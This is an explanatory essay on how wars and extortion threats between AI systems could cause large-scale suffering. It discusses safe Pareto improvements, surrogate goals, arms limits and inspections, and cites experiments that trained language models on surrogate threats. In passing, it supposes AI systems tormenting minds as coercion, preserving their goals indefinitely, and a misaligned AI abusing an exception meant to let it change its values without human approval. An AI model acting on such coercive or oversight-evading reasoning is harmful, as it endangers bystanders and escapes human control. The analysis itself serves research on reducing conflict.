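A threatener has some reason to stop early. Once B has refused for good, further torment uses up A's resources and gains it nothing, except perhaps a reputation that helps it threaten others, whereas each side in a war can hope that another battle will bring victory. But A may have made its threat credible by building a machine that would punish B for as long as B held the mining station, with no way to switch it off. The beginner's guide points out that an AI system will generally try to preserve its own goals, so a system that had come to value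 punishment for its own sake might continue forever.

A share of resources also represents different amounts at different times. If an early war used half the resources of a single solar system, and a threat carried out after the civilisation had spread used 1% of the resources of 1,000 similar systems, the threat would use 20 times as much each year. The two shares are comparable only if they are fractions of the same total.

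The speed of minds can also be counted twice. A mind that runs twice as fast has twice as many experiences in a year, but it also needs about twice as much computation. If the resource share already measures computation, the duration should therefore be in calendar years, not subjective years.

### Rare outcomes behind the averages

Two risks can have the same expected suffering but very different worst cases. A 1% chance of a threat that uses 1% of all resources has the same expected resource use as a 0.01% chance of a threat that uses all of them, but the worst outcome is 100 times worse in the second case.

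The average can also be a poor guide to what usually happens. Suppose 99 of every 100 carried-out threats use 0.01% of all resources, and the other one uses 99%. The average is about 1%, as in the case of a large war and a small threat. With the controllers' value of 0.0005 for S × I, a war that used half of all resources would cause 2.5 times as much suffering as a typical carried-out threat, assuming they lasted equally long. The rare large threat would cause almost 4,000 times as much suffering as the war. Someone who had seen dozens of carried-out threats might conclude that they were less serious than war, even though they would be worse in expectation.

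The beginner's guide suggests concentrating on the worst outcomes because steering the future away from them and towards a typical outcome could prevent many times more suffering than removing all the suffering from a typical future. The guide also notes that this reasoning applies only if the worst outcomes are likely enough to matter. There is no direct evidence that they would happen, and most intelligent agents have reasons to pursue goals other than causing suffering.

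Human wars have rare extremes too. A post on the EA Forum, *Can a war cause human extinction*, quotes Stephen Clare's estimates for this century: a 45% chance of direct conflict between great powers, about a 10% chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War, and about a 1% chance of a war that causes human extinction. If extinction killed the eight billion people now alive, a 1% chance would mean 80 million expected deaths, the same as a 10% chance of a war that killed 800 million. The post disputes the 1%, and at 0.01% the expected number would be only 800,000. These figures count deaths rather than suffering, which extinction would also end, but an average of war suffering could depend just as heavily on one uncertain probability.

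People sometimes argue for focusing on a few terrible scenarios because the severity of wars and natural disasters follows a power law, in which extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Baumann, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, finds this plausible at first sight but challenges it. Some caution is mathematically justified, because power laws differ in how much of the total harm comes from the worst events.

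In the simplest power law, an event at least twice as bad is 2^α times less likely, where α is greater than 1. The worst fraction f of events causes a fraction f^(1 − 1/α) of the total suffering. If α is 1.1, the worst 1% of events cause about 66% of the suffering. If α is 2, they cause only 10%.

Nobody knows what α would be for wars between AI systems or for their threats, and it might differ between the two. A simple power law can't hold indefinitely in either case, because no party can use more resources than exist. At that limit, a carried-out threat could use everything to cause agony, while a war would still need some resources for engines and armour.

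## Ways to reduce war suffering

Preventing a war between AI systems would spare everyone the war would have hurt. If prevention failed, the parties might still agree to fight with fewer sentient programs or to keep the fighting away from bystanders. Measures that reduce the side effects of war may do nothing about carried-out threats, and vice versa.

### Making peace easier to reach

Wars can start because one side doesn't know how strong the other is, so one remedy is to let each side prove its strength. If AI system B can do this and is very strong, it has a reason to, because AI system A will then offer it a better settlement. If B stays silent, A will assume that B is not very strong. B therefore has a reason to prove its strength even if it is only fairly strong, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level of strength, down to the weakest. Clifton notes that the possibility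 of proof can sometimes be enough to bring about full disclosure. B may still hold back if the proof would expose a secret weapon. In that case, B could disclose its secrets on condition that A first binds itself not to use them against B.

Imperfect disclosure can make war more likely than no disclosure. In the earlier example, a star is worth 100 units, war destroys 30, and B has either a 50% or an 80% chance of winning. If A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, it offers 56, which B always accepts. Now suppose A can first run an inspection that is right 70% of the time. If the result is that B is weak, A puts the chance that B is strong at only 30% and risks offering 35. A strong B refuses this offer, and they fight. The inspection therefore raises the chance of war from zero to 15%. A perfect inspection would bring it back to zero.

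Clifton warns that small improvements in credibility could also increase the losses from threats by emboldening parties to make more of them. For example, AI systems with crude ways of binding themselves might make 10 threats a year, of which the targets refuse six and the threateners carry out three. With better ways of binding themselves, they might make 50 threats, of which the targets refuse 10 and the threateners carry out all 10. If every target believed every threat and gave in, the threateners would carry out none, but extortion would be widespread.

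A joint successor built to honour a treaty would avoid many of these problems. Its makers could no longer fight or threaten each other once they had handed over their weapons. But if both makers were indifferent to suffering, a successor that served them faithfully would be too. It would run programs that suffer as readily as they had, and it could still threaten outsiders.

Developers could also try to make AI systems less inclined to fight. Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward a system for harming its rivals, provided that this doesn't make the system less competitive. A spiteful system would be more willing to start wars and carry out threats, so this could reduce both. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants even otherwise misaligned systems to keep the motivation to avoid catastrophic conflict, because such systems might not bother to use clever bargaining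 methods. However, a system could still put a controller that suffers in a missile without being spiteful.

### Settling a dispute without fighting

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain or fight that leaves none of them worse off, however the original interaction would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to claim the desert or only to defend its existing territory. If both commissions send armies, a devastating war follows.

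The countries could instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home, send only a political leader to make any claim, and treat incompatible claims as if they were as bad as the war. The commissions would then face the same strategic choice as before, so they should make the same decisions. If they would have gone to war, the two leaders now make incompatible claims, which hurts nobody. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise a country that kept its army could take the desert.

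This works even if nobody can predict what the commissions will decide. It assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

A lottery can also replace a war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who allocate a territory by lottery, with each party's chance equal to its chance of winning the war. If B would win a war over the star 80% of the time, fighting would give B 56 units on average and A 14. The lottery would give them an average of 80 and 20, because nothing is destroyed. But the loser must be unable to break the deal and fight.

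The parties also need to agree roughly on each side's odds of winning. Suppose someone proposes an even lottery, but each side believes it has an 80% chance of winning a war. Each then expects 50 units from the lottery and 56 from fighting, so they fight.

A simulated war could settle the conflict despite this disagreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes parties that bargain as they would have anyway, but commit to honour the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. Each side in the example would expect to win the simulation 80% of the time, and so would expect 80 units from it. They only need to agree that the simulation is fair, not on who would win. Agreeing on its fairness could still be difficult, since each side would have to reveal its forces to the simulation and trust that the other had not hidden any.

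Simulating a war instead of fighting it would leave real cities and data centres standing, but the simulation could itself contain suffering. A fully detailed simulation of a battle with a million sentient combatants would contain a million simulated minds, and more if it included a city's residents.

Some of this suffering would be easy to avoid. If the residents' feelings had no effect on who won, the parties could leave those feelings out. They would also need only one run, because a simulation that B wins 80% of the time is a lottery with the right odds. Running it 10,000 times to measure those odds would create far more minds for no benefit. A coarse simulation would be safer still, but a party that relied on subtle tactics might reject it as unfair. The weighted lottery contains no minds, so it is the better choice whenever the parties can agree on the odds without detailed simulations.

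The Center sees single combat as a historical precedent for safe Pareto improvements. Two champions fighting in place of their armies also replace a large war with a much smaller contest. But the losing champion's army can still attack afterwards, whereas AI systems might be able to bind their forces to the result in advance.

### Why the parties might not agree

A party might fear that making conflict less harmful would encourage its opponent to demand more, as insurance can encourage people to take risks. It could protect itself by agreeing to such measures only if it can verify that the opponent's demands are the same as they would have been without them.

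DiGiovanni and colleagues study when this kind of protection is enough. In their model, each side submits a program that can read the other's code. The programs first compute what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result would be wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise, they follow their original plans.

In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first user gets 3 points from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second user gets the reverse. Both get 1 point from slot 3, and nothing if they don't meet. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, the users don't meet. Assistants willing to renegotiate can move to slot 3, where each user gets 1 point, the same as if their assistant had given in.

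DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side in a dispute prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least far enough that neither does worse than if it had conceded everything. The proof assumes that each side can read the other's code precisely and doesn't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. Hostile AI systems might not meet either condition.

The parties could also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which might recreate the original dispute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, tested several methods on 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Letting the players commit to pay each other made safe Pareto improvements available substantially more often, but it tended to make choosing between them harder because the players had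 more ways to divide the gains.

They also describe a scheme that involves an outsider. Suppose A and B would lose 30 units to a war if bargaining failed. They could instead agree never to fight, and to pay the outsider 30 units if bargaining fails. They would still lose as much from failure, so they would have no new reason to bargain recklessly, but they would avoid the destruction of war. They would sell the outsider the right to this payment in advance and share the proceeds. An outsider who thought there was a 10% chance of failure should be willing to pay up to three units for it. The scheme works only if the outsider cannot influence the bargaining. If no outsider wanted to bet, two pairs of rivals could swap their rights to such payments.

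A safe Pareto improvement protects the parties to a conflict but doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. For example, two AI systems might both benefit from replacing a battle between mindless drones with a simulation full of suffering minds. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to someone who chooses which game other people will play and who can rank the outcomes by criteria other than the players' interests. A regulator with the power to decide how AI systems settle their disputes could use such a ranking to count bystanders' suffering.

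If the parties replace a war with a simulation, they also have to decide how to handle threats. If A would have punished B by tormenting minds, a faithful simulation of that punishment would torment minds too. The parties would need a harmless substitute that B wanted to avoid just as much.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal provides this kind of substitute. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, gives the example of an agent that comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Suppose A wants B's mining station and knows that B cares about suffering. B could protect the minds that A might torment as follows:

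1. B changes its goals, or builds a successor, so that it minds the sphere slightly more than it minds the torment.
2. B proves to A that the change is real.
3. A threatens to make the sphere unless B hands over the station.
4. B is as likely to give in as it would have been to the original threat.
5. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, the result is a harmless lump of platinum.

Suppose A makes 100 threats, B refuses 20 of them, and A carries out 10. With the surrogate goal, A makes 10 spheres instead of tormenting minds 10 times. B gives in 80 times either way, so a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion.

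Making the sphere should take A about as many resources as the torment would have. If it takes far fewer, A has a reason to make more threats. If it takes far more, A may go back to threatening minds, or punish B for adopting the goal at all. A might also threaten both the minds and the sphere to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests that B should care about the sphere's size, so that A can raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger one.

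This balance is hard to get right when the parties have private information. Baumann calls this a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, because the parties will usually not know exactly how attractive different threats are. B also has to convince A that the change is real. Baumann notes that announcing the change is easier before B makes it, because afterwards B would rather keep its fear of platinum spheres secret. But A might also be able to check the change later by running a faithful simulation of B.

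Surrogate goals would not reduce the suffering that fighting causes as a side effect. When A destroys a power station to stop B's factories, it isn't trying to upset B, so making B care about spheres gives A no reason to spare the power station. In the earlier example of a war with 70 units of side-effect suffering and 50 units from carried-out threats, a perfect surrogate goal would remove only the 50. A surrogate goal also might not stop a threat from leading to war. If B would have invaded A in response to the torment of minds, it might invade over the sphere instead.

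In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the target's side of this idea in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, fraudsters threaten to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in their directory. In the surrogate version, the fraudsters threaten to burn the same amount of their own money. The researchers aimed to make a model equally likely to give in to both threats.

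Instructing the models to treat surrogate and ordinary threats alike worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better. So did a three-step method in which a model detected the surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and answered the translated threat in a new conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.

The researchers also checked whether the models had become too likely to stop money from burning in general, using 1,216 situations with no threat to burn it. The three-step method changed the models' probability of acting by about one to five percentage points, compared with about nine for fine-tuning. But the experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and threats written in advance, so they don't show whether a real threatener would switch to the harmless target.

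An AI system might also lose the chance to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't change its goals. The developers could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach anyone who can approve the change, although a misaligned AI might abuse this exception. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements.

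### When refusing to yield leads to war

A target could also discourage threats by committing never to give in. If the other system knows the target will refuse, it only makes itself worse off by threatening to torment minds. But the same commitment could start a war if that system can gain by using force.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war over the star, so each expects 35 units from fighting. A offers to take 40 and leave B with 60. If B has committed never to give up anything under pressure, it refuses and they fight, although both would have preferred the deal. Refusing to yield therefore works best against a party that would gain nothing from carrying out its threat.

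B could commit to a narrower rule, refusing any demand backed by harm that A would have no other reason to cause but negotiating over anything A could profitably take by force. A would then have a reason to exaggerate how much it could gain by force. Baumann warns that it is quite difficult even to distinguish threats from offers of mutually beneficial trade.

A rule that prevents threats could therefore increase suffering overall. In the example with 70 units of side-effect suffering and 50 from carried-out threats, suppose firmness halves the harm from threats but increases side-effect suffering from war by 50%. The total rises from 120 units to 130.

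Surrogate goals avoid some of this conflict between aims, because they don't require B to become more or less willing to give in. Baumann suggests that an agent should consider adopting one before trying tougher measures, so that any punishment for its toughness is already aimed at something harmless. The order also matters for war, because if B fixes its demands first, knowing that any threats will later fall on a sphere it doesn't yet care about, it may demand too much. A successor that already cares about the sphere has more reason to be careful when setting the demands.

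### Limits on how a war is fought

If the parties do fight, they could agree to use controllers that don't feel pain. A party that cared about the controllers could publish a painless design that worked as well as the existing one and cost no more. An indifferent enemy would lose nothing by using it, though the enemy might suspect a hidden flaw.

If painless controllers worked less well, neither side would want to be the only one using them. Suppose each side has 50 units of arms, its chance of winning equals its share of all arms, and painless controllers make its arms 10% less effective. If one side switched alone, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 47%. If both switched, each would still have a 50% chance. A side indifferent to suffering would therefore lose almost nothing by agreeing to switch, but it would also gain nothing, so it would need some other reason to accept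 inspections.

A party that cares about suffering could offer to pay others to avoid causing it, but this could invite threats, just as paying to protect a city's inhabitants could. The party would be safer if it adopted a surrogate goal before making the offer.

Inspection could also give away military secrets. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect private hardware with full access, report any violation, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. In a war, such an inspector could report whether a missile controller complied with the agreement and nothing else. The inspected party could still replace the controller after the inspector left.

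No inspector has a reliable test for suffering, so an agreement would have to ban features that people suspect are linked to it, such as copied human minds in weapons or alarms that a controller can't switch off. If those suspicions were wrong, the parties could obey every rule and still cause suffering. A ban on copied minds would be easier to justify than a ban on alarms, because a detailed copy of a human mind is much more likely to suffer than a simple alarm.

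Limits on simulations would be even harder to verify. Bostrom and Shulman argue that protecting digital minds may require society to monitor harm that happens entirely within an AI's private thoughts. A warring party would have to let inspectors examine its planning computers, which would contain its most valuable secrets. It might use coarse simulations anyway because they need less computing power, but it would lose that incentive whenever extra detail helped it win.

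Bostrom and Shulman would allow a happy digital actor to play a character in pain, as long as the actor doesn't create an inner model of the character that suffers. The parties could adopt the same rule for war planning. Their AI systems could then predict a frightened gunner's mistakes, but only without recreating the fear. It would be very hard for an outsider to tell whether the parties had followed the rule.

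Arms limits are easier to verify than bans on detailed simulations, because warships are harder to hide than computation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the fact. A limit on the number of warships might work this way if the other side could count the ships later, but a ban on detailed simulations might leave no evidence to check.

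Even a system that doesn't care about suffering could want an arms limit. In the simplest model of arming, two systems with 100 units each spend 50 on arms and expect to have 50 units after the fight. If both cut arms spending to 25, each still has an even chance of winning but expects 75. But a system that secretly kept 45 units of arms would expect about 84, so both systems would need to be able to detect cheating early enough to respond.

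The effect of arms limits on suffering would also depend on how the parties used the resources they saved. Conduct limits would do little to stop parties from carrying out threats, since a party can torment minds without warships and might break any rule against it to put pressure on its target. A ban on holding captured minds could help if inspectors could enforce it.

### Protecting bystanders

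Two AI systems that don't care about bystanders have no obvious reason to spare a hospital or a data centre full of digital minds. Making such a site's survival useful to both could give them one. For example, each could store backups of its records in the data centre. But if one side also stored weapons plans there, the other would have a reason to attack, and the minds would become shields. The site would be safest if it held things that both sides wanted to keep and nothing that helped either fight.

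A peaceful third party could enforce the protection by cutting off trade with anyone who attacked the site. This would work even on a system indifferent to suffering, as long as it valued the trade more than the attack. A third party that threatened to punish violations by causing suffering would recreate the problem it was trying to solve.

Some protections don't need the warring parties' cooperation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later for restrictions imposed for safety. People could likewise store inactive copies of bystander minds far from any likely battlefield. A stored copy can't suffer while it isn't running, and people could restart it after the war. This could save a mind from permanent loss, but it wouldn't help an original still running in a damaged data centre. That one would need a separate safeguard,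 such as a timer that paused it after a month without contact.

Before a war, a party that cared about digital minds could install such timers on every computer it controlled. The timers would also limit the harm from some threats that were carried out. If A captured one of these computers and used the minds on it to threaten B, the minds would pause after a month unless A disabled the timer. But A could still torment minds it had created itself.
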